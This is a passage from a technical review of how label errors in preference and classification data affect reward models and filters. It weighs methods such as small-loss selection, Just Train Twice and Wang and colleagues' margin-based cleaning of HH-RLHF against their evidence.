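q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which means q − 0.5 = (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

When 30% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the same response stays ahead, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the pair correctly. Shen and colleagues saw this in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing. But each comparison carries less information. At 30% flips, the distance from an even split shrinks to 40% of what it was, so a model needs roughly six times as many comparisons to detect the preference equally well.

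This limits what a filter can gain by removing random errors. If 8% of labels are random errors, a true 90% preference appears in the data as about 84%. Removing every error restores the 90% and makes the reward model more confident, but doesn't change which response wins. Extra confidence isn't always an improvement. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.18 to 0.09. However, dropping correct labels on hard examples can change which response wins if most of the remaining labels are wrong.

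Other results suggest that random errors matter more than this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, flipping 20% of the labels lowered an ordinarily trained reward model's RewardBench score by 14 points when the training data were Skywork-Reward, but by less than one point when they were HH-RLHF. Accuracy at ranking pairs may also understate the harm to a language model trained against the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues found that such a language model won 74% of its comparisons when the reward model had learned from unflipped labels, and 49% when 30% of the labels were flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler, that 10% more flips can reduce a language model's win rate by 30%.

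### Errors that depend on the comparison

The formula above assumes the same flip rate for every comparison. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in real data are concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, because these prompts tire annotators, can be interpreted in different ways, and mislead language models used as judges. They call this instance-dependent noise and write the error rate as ρ(x), where x is the prompt and response.

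The difference matters most where ρ(x) exceeds 50%. Suppose annotators prefer a confident but false answer on 60% of one type of technical question. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to score the false answers higher. The wrong labels then have the lower loss, so small-loss selection keeps them and drops the correct 40%. More labels of the same kind would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

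Xu and colleagues try to estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is to a language model, and the size of the margin. Their training method gives a comparison less weight as its estimated flip rate rises, no weight at 50%, and treats the label as reversed above that. But these features measure difficulty, so the method can easily mistake a hard comparison for one with an unreliable label. The labels alone can't correct this mistake, because different explanations can fit them equally well. If 70% of labels on similar comparisons favour A, people may sincerely split 70 to 30, or 90% may prefer A with a quarter of the labels flipped, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

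Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five preference datasets with Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people (Reddit users) | 47.8% |

These figures are the shares of labels that were flagged, and nobody checked how many of those labels were wrong. Confident learning also assumes one error rate per category, the kind of assumption Pan and colleagues reject for preference data. The two highest figures are especially doubtful. The analysis counts 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, about twice its 161,000 training comparisons, which suggests that it classified each response separately as "chosen" or "rejected". A decent response can be chosen over a bad one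 and rejected in favour of a better one, so a model given only that response often cannot predict its label. Random guesses would contradict half of the labels even if every label were correct.

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a recorded label and a prediction is larger when the two disagree and when they belong to responses with different content. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, equal to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, and ignores the labels with the largest mismatch. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar responses than wrong labels are, and that systematic errors could break the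 assumption. A correct label that differs from the labels of similar responses also breaks it.

They tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, after converting ratings into two categories and flipping 20% of the training labels at random. Further tests used other fixed rates, sometimes a different one for each category, but none flipped labels more often on difficult prompts. The table gives the squared error on unaltered test labels, where lower is better. ILDE was the strongest of the roughly 15 competing methods.

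| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM, ignoring similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching barely improved on ordinary training here. SelectiveRM did best on all three datasets, but a version of it that did not use similarity between responses did nearly as well, so most of the improvement did not depend on comparing a label with its neighbours.

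## High-loss examples that were rare rather than wrong

A network can have a high loss on a correctly labelled example because the data contain few others like it. Small-loss selection and agreement filters tend to discard such examples along with mislabelled ones. But networks need many of these rare examples, and examining a model's mistakes is a good way to find minority groups in the data.

### Why it pays to fit an example seen only once

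Large networks usually fit almost all their training labels, including obvious errors, and still predict well on new data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains this by dividing each category into subtypes. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species from many angles. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, so many appear only once in the training data. If a network can't infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to have a good chance of correctly labelling new examples of the same subtype.

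Memorising an example helps only if others of its subtype turn up later. If the dataset has n examples, a subtype that makes up about 1/n of all data will probably turn up again, but one a hundred times rarer hardly ever will. A single example doesn't show which kind of subtype it belongs to, but the rarest subtypes seldom get into the dataset at all. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 subtypes each have a frequency of 1/n and 10,000 each have a frequency of 0.01/n. On average, 368 of the more common subtypes and 99 of the rarer ones appear exactly once, so 79% of these lone examples are worth memorising.

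Feldman's main result puts a price on failing to fit them:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subtype, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a subtype that appeared exactly once. Feldman calculated τ₁ for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subtypes, where the kth most common subtype is 1/k as frequent as the most common one. He found that τ₁ is about 0.47/n and that about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. A model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

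The argument also covers possible label errors when an example is the only one of its subtype. Its recorded label may be wrong but is still the best evidence available. The harm from not fitting it shrinks by a factor κ, the margin by which the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. When the data contain many similar examples, a model can learn the right answer from their labels, and memorising an error doesn't help and may do harm. Both kinds of example can have a high loss, but on this theory it is fairly safe to drop a label that contradicts many close neighbours and harmful to drop one that has none.

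The model is abstract, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They defined the memorisation of an example as the probability that a network labels it correctly when it is in the training data, minus that probability when it is left out. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, because retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. Each example was in the training data of some networks but not others, so they could compare the two groups for every example without training more networks.

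An example's memorisation score is roughly the share of networks not trained on it that predict a different label, because networks trained on it nearly always reproduce its label. Removing the most memorised examples therefore resembles Brodley and Friedl's cross-validated filter, with votes from thousands of networks that differ in random seed and training subset.

About 32% of ImageNet examples had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. So the examples whose labels many networks failed to predict contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones. Feldman and Zhang found a mixture of unusual pictures, outliers and errors among the high-scoring examples they looked at, but they didn't count the errors. The gap of 0.8 points is modest, and few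 developers would remove a third of their data. Removing only the highest-scoring examples would take out a higher proportion of errors and might do no harm.

More direct evidence comes from measuring influence, the change in accuracy on one test example when a given training example is added to the training data. Feldman and Zhang looked for training examples with a memorisation score of at least 0.25 that each raised accuracy on some test example of the same category by at least 15 points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs. Removing the training pictures in those pairs, at most 2% of the training data, cut test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. For 774 of those test pictures, only one training picture had an influence of at least 15 points.

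Some of this effect comes from how people collected the pictures. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same photo session. But more than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of those showed similar scenes from different sources.

Influence can distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones, because only the useful ones improve the model's performance on other examples. *SoK* (2023), another survey, points out that memorisation alone doesn't show this difference. But measuring influence takes thousands of training runs and a trusted test set that contains the rare subtypes.

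Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 measurements with other network architectures and found that they memorised largely the same examples. A committee of different architectures trained on the same data would therefore reject many of the same rare pictures. As a shortcut, they then retrained only the last layer, using features from a network already trained on every label. The number of examples with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38 because the features already contained information about the labels. A held-out check of this kind would therefore miss almost all the memorised examples unless it retrained the whole network.

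### Giving extra weight to a model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the signal behind small-loss selection for the opposite purpose. They wanted models that work for every group, including groups that break a common pattern. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network can do well on average by using the background, but it then fails on waterbirds shown on land.

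The method has two stages:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop early or regularise it so that it can't memorise everything. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
2. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each example in the error set a fixed number of times.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and three other tasks. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words usually signal a contradiction. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity. Group DRO, the strongest comparison, directly minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, but requires a group label for each training example.

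| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Just Train Twice, average | Just Train Twice, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

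Accuracy on the worst group rose by 16 points on average, and average accuracy fell by about 4. Liu and colleagues then used the known group labels to see what the error sets contained:

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Worst group's share of error set | Share of the worst group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
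| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

A filter that dropped the error set would have deleted between 67% and 97% of the worst group. In Waterbirds, it would have removed seven of every eight waterbirds on land but almost none of the landbirds on land, whose share of the error set was one-fiftieth of their share of the full data. Losing a group that makes up 1% of the data might barely change average accuracy.

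The error set was useful because of its mix of groups. When Liu and colleagues swapped each example in the Waterbirds error set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. High loss was a useful sign of minority membership only when they already knew which groups to look for, because they needed a small validation set with known groups to choose settings such as when to stop the first model. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training.

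### Easy, ambiguous and hard regions of a dataset

In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues found both errors and valuable examples among those that are hard for a model. They trained the language model RoBERTa on four language datasets and recorded the probability it gave each example's label after every training pass. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues later tested these statistics on acknowledged annotator mistakes and got weak results.

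Plotting the two statistics against each other gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, and make up most of the data. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Examples with high variability are called ambiguous because the model's predictions for them keep changing. Where several people had labelled each example, their disagreement was associated with low confidence, and variability added little information about that disagreement.

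Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of the data at a time and tested them on material from outside the dataset:

| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.0% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 87.2% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 87.6% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

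Training on the ambiguous third beat training on the full data every time. So did training on the hard-to-learn third, though sometimes by a margin too small to mean much. The third with the highest confidence is roughly what a strict small-loss rule would keep. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a missing word refers to, training on that third scored 83.9%, worse than training on a random third. But when a model was trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than random guessing. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed this.

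To test for label errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, choosing only easy-to-learn examples, and retrained the model. The retrained model had low confidence in the flipped labels, and a simple classifier that used only this confidence separated the flipped examples perfectly from clean ones. Applied to the original labels, the same classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande. A similar classifier flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabelled samples without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones.

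Detection was perfect on planted errors but fell to 67% to 76% on real data, even with ambiguous cases counted as successes. The hard-to-learn third of SNLI can contain errors and still be worth training on because the 15,000 flagged examples make up less than a tenth of it. A filter that removed the whole third would discard mostly correct labels.

### When the labels really are wrong

Defenders of filtering can fairly reply that up-weighting a model's mistakes also up-weights the annotators' mistakes. Of 1,000 Waterbirds training pictures, about 55 are in the error set, and 10 or 11 of those show waterbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the labels can add nearly 100 mislabeled pictures to that set. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that this much noise impaired methods that focus on high-loss examples.

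Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on Waterbirds in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, KNN-RAD first corrects labels to match those of similar pictures, and POTER is Jo and colleagues' method.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
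|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

With two possible labels, 52% is close to guessing. Group DRO also failed, even though it was given the group of every training picture, because it too responds to high losses.

POTER weights training examples without using their loss. It builds a reference set, mainly from the minority groups, using a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. For each training picture labelled "waterbird", it measures how well the picture matches the reference waterbirds on land. A real waterbird on land matches well and gets a high weight, while a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" matches badly and gets a low weight.

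Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only within the minority groups. As the flip rate there rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's accuracy on the worst group fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, since most of the similar pictures now had the wrong label too. POTER still reached 78.3%. Small-loss selection would also have trouble here, because a waterbird on land with the label "landbird" matches its background, so a model that relies on backgrounds gives the wrong label a low loss.

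*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports similar success with a different method, which gave mislabelled minority examples almost no weight even when up to 40% of labels were flipped. This method also needs a carefully labelled set with known groups. Both methods therefore rely on a small set in which people have already separated rare examples from wrong ones, and use it to decide how to treat the rest of the data.

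### Separating the two without extra labels

Oh and colleagues proposed up-weighting the examples on which the model is most uncertain, whatever their labels. In a simplified setting, they proved that label errors are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but not among the most uncertain examples. This is because a model's uncertainty about a picture doesn't depend on the picture's label. In practice, a network's uncertainty is reliable only if the network hasn't memorised the label errors and isn't overconfident, so their method includes extra steps to prevent both.

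Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, studied how predictions change during training. Even when a correctly labelled picture of a dog is hard to classify, the network's probability for "dog" tends to rise faster than its probability for any other category. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog", the probability for "cat" rises faster at first. Their method tracks the gap in probability between the recorded label and each alternative, and accepts the label if a statistical test finds that every gap is growing. They add the accepted examples to those an existing filter kept.

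On CIFAR-100, this method raised the share of correct labels kept by one loss-based filter from 69% to 82% across random, structured and real human label errors, without letting in noticeably more wrong labels. The final model improved less. With real human errors, its test accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.7%, and accuracy with three other filters rose by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The method assumes that each example is more likely to carry its true label than any other label. It still helped when the errors followed a pattern, such as trucks labelled as cars, but it can't help if most labels on some kind of picture are wrong.

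A filter can also seem better at keeping correct labels only because it removes fewer examples. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* when they tried to protect difficult examples. They corrupted 5% of a dataset, mostly by changing labels, and cleaned it with a method based on each example's neighbours, its distance from the centre of its cluster and how hard it is to learn. The simplest version removed about 15% of the data, including nearly all the corrupted examples, but only a third of what it removed was corrupt. At this low rate of corruption, most of the clean examples it removed were hard to learn. They redesigned the method to isolate those examples, and the new version seemed much better, but the advantage disappeared when they made both versions remove the same number of examples.

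Difficult examples may be only partly separable from mislabelled ones, because difficult examples are more likely to be mislabelled. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that in CIFAR-10H, a set of pictures that many people have labelled, 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones are on pictures where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true category. If 5% of all labels were wrong, about a quarter of the labels on these harder pictures would be wrong. A filter that can measure only difficulty would keep or drop those wrong labels together with the right ones.

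### What applies to preference data

Feldman's argument should apply to a comparison that is the only one of its kind, such as one about an obscure legal procedure. With two possible labels, κ is the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. If annotators judge such comparisons correctly 90% of the time, a lone comparison keeps 80% of its value, and if they are right only 60% of the time, it keeps 20%. But the estimated losses in accuracy may not carry over to reward models, because they depend on the model being unable to infer the label from other data. A reward model can often apply what it has learned about accuracy or relevance to an unfamiliar subject.

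The findings on minority groups should also apply wherever a reward model relies on a shortcut. If longer responses usually win, comparisons in which the shorter response is better are the equivalent of waterbirds on land. A filter on label agreement will tend to remove them, which makes length an even better predictor of the remaining labels and strengthens the shortcut. A few hundred comparisons that people have carefully reread and sorted by type would be the equivalent of group-labelled validation data.

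Feldman's lowest achievable error, the test accuracies in the removal experiments and the clean reference set in POTER all depend on each example having one true label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) explicitly assumes this and treats variation between annotators as a separate problem, but in preference data, dealing with that variation is part of the task.

The methods for keeping rare examples would probably not keep labels that reflect a minority view. A comparison has only one alternative to the recorded label, so Pan, Wei and colleagues' test only checks whether the margin rises during training. If most people who labelled similar comparisons preferred the other response, the margin will fall at first, just as it does for an error. Selecting by uncertainty would pick out comparisons with margins close to zero, which include near-ties and evenly divided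 opinions as well as unfamiliar subjects, but it would miss a 90 to 10 split that the model predicts well. To keep the views of the 10%, a developer would have to know who gave each label or collect several labels for the same comparison.

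## Ten reward models trained on the data they judge

Much of the current practice in cleaning preference data with reward models goes back to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which Wang and colleagues posted in January 2024. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and used the margins to sort the same data into incorrect, ambiguous and correct comparisons. Within a week they released the margins and the training code through their *MOSS-RLHF* (2023) repository. Yeh and Li credit this study as the source of the mean-margin filter in their benchmark.

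A peer-reviewed version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the Findings of the EMNLP conference that November. It adds a second dataset, two general benchmarks and a section on limitations, and drops some experiments with contrastive learning and meta-learning. It keeps the central claim that a reward model's margin shows how good a comparison's label is.

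### One margin from ten models

According to the *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, the researchers shuffled HH-RLHF and split it into about 151,000 comparisons for training and 17,000 for validation. They trained ten reward models from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the same training comparisons in a different order each time, so the ten models form a seed ensemble. For each comparison, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. They call the mean preference strength.

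About 25% of the training comparisons had a negative mean margin. In the second dataset, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, about 15% did. In the paper's example of an incorrect label, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The choice was almost certainly a slip, but its mean margin of −5.86 is far from typical, since even the lowest 5% of the data averages above −3.

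The 25% is roughly what one would expect given how often annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 70% between crowdworkers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a share m of people would give the less popular label to a comparison, two people chosen at random agree with probability 1 − 2m(1 − m). Agreement of 70% then implies m = 18%, and agreement of 60% implies 28%. These are minimums, because the average share is higher if some comparisons are more divided than others. So around a quarter of the labels may well go against the majority's choice, but we can't tell from the agreement rate how many of those are mistakes rather than matters of taste.

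The standard deviation was highest for comparisons with the lowest and highest means, and lowest in between. A spread rule applied to these data would therefore start by deleting the clearest errors and the clearest correct labels, while keeping the near-ties. This pattern arises partly because differences in scale between models affect large margins more than small ones. If one model's scores are stretched by 10% relative to another's, a margin of 5 changes by 0.5, but a margin of 0.1 changes by only 0.01.

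### Judging labels the models have already learned

All ten models had trained on the labels they were judging. Brodley and Friedl had used cross-validation to avoid this problem. If the models had learned a wrong label, its margin would be positive and the filter would miss the error.

How much this matters depends on how long the models trained. In the study's later experiments, an ordinary reward model reached its best validation accuracy after about 4,500 steps of 32 comparisons each, just short of one pass through the training data, and accuracy then fell as the model overfitted. *Iterative Data Smoothing* also reports that reward models get worse after one pass. Its remedy is to update the labels with the model's own predictions during each pass, so it too relies on a model judging its own training data.

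If the ten models stopped after one pass over the data, as the study's later reward models did, training on the labels they judged probably had a modest effect. They rejected 25% of those labels, while the study's ordinary reward model rejected about 30% of validation labels, which it had not seen. The five-point gap, or roughly 7,500 training comparisons, is a crude estimate of how many labels the models accepted only because they had trained on them. After several passes, the models would have accepted nearly every label, so the filter would have found very little.

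Training on a label mostly biases its margin upward, so a comparison whose mean margin is still negative conflicts with what the models learned from the rest of the data.

Models trained on so many bad labels may still be able to recognise them, because random flips do limited harm to a reward model's rankings, as Shen and colleagues found. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same for HH-RLHF, where a small reward model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped. But the correlation between scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, which leaves no signal in the labels. Reward models trained on noisy data may therefore reject labels partly because the annotator preferred the shorter response, as in the example about studying.

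### GPT-4 as arbiter

To test whether the margins tracked label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set. They sorted it by mean margin, divided it into groups of 500 and counted how often GPT-4 chose the same response as the human annotator:

| Group of 500 validation comparisons | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean margins | 16.4% |
| Mean margins closest to zero | 54.4% |
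| Highest mean margins | 95.6% |

This is the study's best evidence, because the ten models hadn't trained on these comparisons and GPT-4 was built separately. The ranking by margin carries over to new data, and GPT-4's labels broadly agree with it. In the group with the lowest margins, GPT-4's labels would have reversed about five of every six original labels.

The lowest 500 comparisons are only about 3% of the validation set, whereas a reward model that is right 70% of the time rejects about 5,000. Agreement with GPT-4 rises from 16% at the bottom of the ranking to 54% around zero, so a typical rejected label is more likely to match GPT-4's choice than a label in the lowest 500. The researchers later flipped the labels on the lowest 10% of the training data, a share about three times as large.

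It is also unclear how far to trust GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and that the humans agreed with one another 93% of the time. They give these figures when describing how people and GPT-4 compared the outputs of finished language models. But the crowdworkers they cite agreed only 60% to 70% of the time, so the annotators who agreed 93% of the time must have had easier pairs or more uniform standards. The 91% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for HH-RLHF, especially for the comparisons where models and annotators conflict.

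GPT-4 also applied a different standard from the annotators. It was asked to pick the response that was both more helpful and more harmless. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and crowdworkers picked the more helpful response for one and the more harmless response for the other. A label that favours practical advice over a refusal, like the one about hiding evidence, may be correct by the worker's standard. But GPT-4 may well reverse it, and so may a reward model trained on a mix of both kinds of data.

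Finally, GPT-4's choices may reflect the majority's tastes. If a fifth of people sincerely prefer brief answers, GPT-4 and the ten models could all disagree with them every time, and that wouldn't be evidence that their labels are mistakes. So the GPT-4 test shows that most labels in the lowest 3% go against what a typical reader would probably choose. Many must be slips like the one about studying, but we can't tell from the test what share of the labels are.

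### Retraining on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues next sorted the training data by mean margin, split it into ten equal parts, and trained a new reward model from scratch on each. They seem to have tested these models on the original human labels, since the paper only later introduces validation sets cleaned by GPT-4.

Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on either of the next two scored about 50%, and the rest did clearly better. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, the models did about as well as models trained on normal data. They concluded that the lowest 20% of the data is incorrect but useful once corrected.

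But sincere labels can produce the same results. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a detailed answer with a brief one. 700 prefer detail, 300 prefer brevity, and all of them record their preference correctly. Reward models trained on all 1,000 labels learn to favour detail, so the 300 labels for brevity end up at the bottom of the ranking. A new model trained on those 300 alone learns to favour brevity and predicts only 30% of new labels correctly. If the 300 labels are flipped, the new model learns to favour detail and predicts 70% correctly, as good as a model trained on everything.

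The researchers selected the tenths with the lowest margins because their labels contradicted what models learn from the full data, so a model trained on them should do badly on a test set that follows the general pattern. Training on the flipped labels amounts to training on the ten models' own predictions. The test shows that the rejected labels contradict a pattern that also holds in new comparisons, so the low margins weren't just quirks of the training set. It can't show whether annotators would withdraw the labels.

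Training on the highest tenth alone didn't produce the best model, even though the ten models' scores supported these labels most strongly and GPT-4 would presumably have confirmed them. Training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was learning surface patterns. This fits Swayamdipta and colleagues' result for the easiest third of WinoGrande. A developer who sets a very high margin threshold would be left with data like the highest tenth.

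### Flipping, smoothing and adaptive margins

The study's authors preferred adjusting the training loss to dropping comparisons. One way is label smoothing, which gives some weight to the opposite label. If p is the predicted probability that the chosen response is better, the loss is

loss = −[(1 − α) ln p + α ln(1 − p)]

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and α = 1 flips the labels fully. Both smoothing and flipping made validation accuracy rise faster and prevented its later decline when applied to the lowest 10% of the whole training set.

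However, the smoothing settings are hard to interpret. The EMNLP paper gives α as 0.05 and 0.2 for the lowest tenth and 0.8 for the highest. Under the formula above, an α of 0.8 would train the model to reverse the labels that should be most reliable. The settings make sense if α is the weight on the recorded label, as it is in another formula in the paper. In that case, smoothing the lowest tenth meant moving 95% or 80% of the weight to the opposite label, which is close to flipping the label. The researchers may therefore never have tried the cautious option of keeping a suspect label but trusting it less. Huang, Sharma and Mao note in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* that developers often choose smoothing settings by rules of thumb.

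The adaptive margin uses the ten models' mean margin, μ, as a target that the new model's score gap has to exceed:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − μ)

The adaptive margin changes which comparisons have the most influence. Suppose one comparison has μ = 4 and another has μ = −2, and the new model currently gives the same margins as the old ones. In ordinary training, the loss has a slope of 0.88 for the rejected label and 0.018 for the accepted one, so the rejected label affects the scores almost 50 times as strongly. With the adaptive margin, both have a slope of 0.5. It is a mild agreement filter that reduces the influence of rejected labels without removing them. Wang and colleagues found that it helped on all kinds of comparison, though accuracy still declined somewhat late in training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead has annotators indicate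 which of two preferences is stronger, so the margins don't have to depend on how far a model agrees with the labels.

The last method, LSAM, combines the two ideas by replacing the recorded label with σ(μ), the probability implied by the ten models' mean margin. A comparison with μ = −2 then counts as only 12% in favour of the response the annotator chose. The human label no longer enters the loss directly, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of μ and leaves the loss unchanged. The new model therefore learns to imitate the average of the old ones.

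LSAM may handle divided opinion better than flipping does. If people split 70 to 30 and the ten models have learned that split, μ is about 0.85 on the majority's labels and −0.85 on the minority's. LSAM trains towards a 70% probability for the majority's choice in both cases, whereas flipping the labels with negative μ would make the data look unanimous. But LSAM preserves a minority view only where the ten models have learned how common it is.

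### Noise, or what annotators consistently prefer

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three versions of the HH-RLHF validation set: one with the original human labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the comparisons where the two agreed. The methods that flipped or softened rejected labels stayed stable on all three, while ordinary training peaked and then declined.

On the original labels, though, ordinary training had the highest peak. The researchers attributed this to fitting noise, since it didn't happen on the two sets cleaned by GPT-4. But fitting random mistakes can't explain the lead, because a model can't learn to predict random mistakes in validation labels it has never seen. If the lead is real, ordinary training must have learned something that annotators do consistently, either a repeated mistake or a preference that GPT-4 doesn't share. The lead was at most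 a few points and could be due to chance.

The cleaned sets can't resolve this because they are biased in the filter's favour. When GPT-4 agrees with the majority, flipping a minority-view label in the training data raises accuracy on GPT-4's labels just as correcting an error does. The third set also excludes every comparison where the annotator and GPT-4 chose differently.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train language models against the new reward models. GPT-4 Turbo compared these with a language model trained against an ordinary reward model, on 100 prompts per category. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties:

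| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Flipping and adaptive margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 |
| LSAM | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Flipping greatly improved harmlessness but did not improve helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think that labels on harmful prompts may be especially noisy, and that the two goals may conflict. The conflict alone could explain much of the result. If workers had correctly preferred a helpful answer to a refusal in many of the flipped comparisons, flipping them would make the language model refuse more often, and GPT-4 Turbo would score it as more harmless.

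On MT-bench, a test with open-ended questions, all four methods scored between 6.1 and 6.3, compared with 5.8 for ordinary training. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, their win rates against ordinary training were between 52% and 55%. Their answers on Arena-Hard were also 5% to 14% longer, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The paper concedes that many of its evaluations "may not be stringent" because clean human preference data are lacking.

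### When the models' verdict becomes the ground truth

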